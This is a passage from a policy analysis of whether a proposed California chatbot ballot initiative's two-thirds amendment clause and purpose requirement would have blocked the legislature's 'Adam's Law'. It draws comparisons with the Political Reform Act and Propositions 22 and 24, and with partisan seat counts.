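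The ordinary procedure also gave companies plenty of influence. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied to shape the bill and that representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the discussions. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) reports that, days before the bill passed, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. It's unclear whether OpenAI had any part in that change.

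### Whether the clause would have blocked Adam's Law

If voters had adopted the initiative before legislators proposed Adam's Law, the two-thirds threshold alone would probably not have stopped the bill. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, both well above two thirds of the members.

These votes are imperfect evidence of what would have happened under the stricter rule. Legislators sometimes support a bill because they know it will pass anyway. The sponsors had also negotiated with the companies beforehand, and might have had to concede more if they had needed 54 Assembly votes instead of 41. The Senate voted 39–0 before July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), so that vote came before the final changes.

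The purpose requirement could have been a bigger obstacle. The initiative gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce its duties and listed that enforcement among its purposes. A company could have argued in court that an amendment letting families sue over the same duties contradicted the measure, however many legislators had voted for the amendment. Legislators could have replied that more enforcement would serve the measure's main aim of protecting children.

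California courts have overturned an amendment on such grounds. In 2016 the legislature used a two-thirds vote to allow public funding of election campaigns, which voters had banned in an earlier initiative. An appeals court struck down the change in 2019 because it conflicted with the purposes of the Political Reform Act, the law it amended.

### Three earlier initiatives

Voters adopted the Political Reform Act by initiative in 1974 to regulate campaign finance, lobbying and conflicts of interest. Its amendment clause resembles the one in the chatbot measure. Two initiatives from 2020 set very different thresholds. Proposition 22 let companies such as Uber and Lyft treat their drivers as independent contractors, and Proposition 24 strengthened the state's privacy law.

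| Initiative | Votes needed in the Assembly and Senate | Amendments by the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Political Reform Act (1974) | Two thirds: 54 and 27 | More than 200 |
| Proposition 22 (2020) | Seven eighths: 70 and 35 | None known by the end of 2025 |
| Proposition 24 (2020) | Simple majority: 41 and 21 | At least five by the end of 2025 |

*All three also require amendments to further the initiative's purposes.*

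The Political Reform Act is strong evidence that a law with a two-thirds clause can still be amended. The legislature has amended the Act about four times a year on average. For most of that period neither party held two thirds of both houses, so most amendments needed votes from both parties. But many of these changes were technical, and the count doesn't include proposals that legislators abandoned because they couldn't get a two-thirds vote.

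Proposition 24 suggests that letting a simple majority amend a technology law can keep it fairly current without leaving it open to weakening. In 2024, for example, the legislature clarified that the law covers personal information held in AI systems and gave extra protection to data from people's nervous systems. Both changes extended privacy protection, which made it easier to argue that they furthered the initiative's purposes.

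Proposition 22 required far more votes for amendments, but the threshold may not be the only reason the legislature made none. The companies had spent about $200 million to win the vote and wanted to keep the result. Many legislators wanted to give drivers the rights of employees. That would have contradicted the initiative's main purpose, so the amendment clause would not have allowed it even with a unanimous vote.

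Legislators did get around part of Proposition 22. Its drafters had tried to extend the seven-eighths rule to laws letting an organisation bargain on drivers' behalf. An appeals court struck down that extension in 2023, and two years later the legislature passed a separate law, which needed only a simple majority, giving drivers the right to unionise. Legislators might similarly have used a separate law to regulate products that the chatbot measure left out, such as voice assistants. A court would then have had to decide whether the measure merely left those products out or was meant to protect them from regulation.

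Comparing three initiatives on different subjects can't isolate the effect of the threshold. The Political Reform Act has also had almost half a century longer than the other two to be amended.

### When one party holds two thirds

In the last election before Adam's Law passed, Democrats won 60 of the 80 Assembly seats and 30 of the 40 Senate seats, so they could have reached two thirds in both houses without any Republican votes. Under a clause like Proposition 22's, they would have needed ten Republicans in the Assembly and five in the Senate even if every Democrat agreed.

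A two-thirds clause would still have made it easier to block a stricter law. If all the Republicans opposed an amendment, a company trying to block it under simple majority rule would have to persuade 20 Assembly Democrats or ten Senate Democrats to vote no or stay away. Under the two-thirds rule, seven in the Assembly or four in the Senate would be enough. A company could therefore concentrate its lobbying on the few most reluctant Democrats, whose votes would decide the outcome.

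The governor could also block any amendment, whatever the threshold. In 2025, Newsom vetoed the stricter bill supported by Common Sense Media after both houses had passed it.

The clause's effect would also have changed with each election. With seven fewer Democrats in the Assembly, every amendment would have needed at least one Republican vote there.
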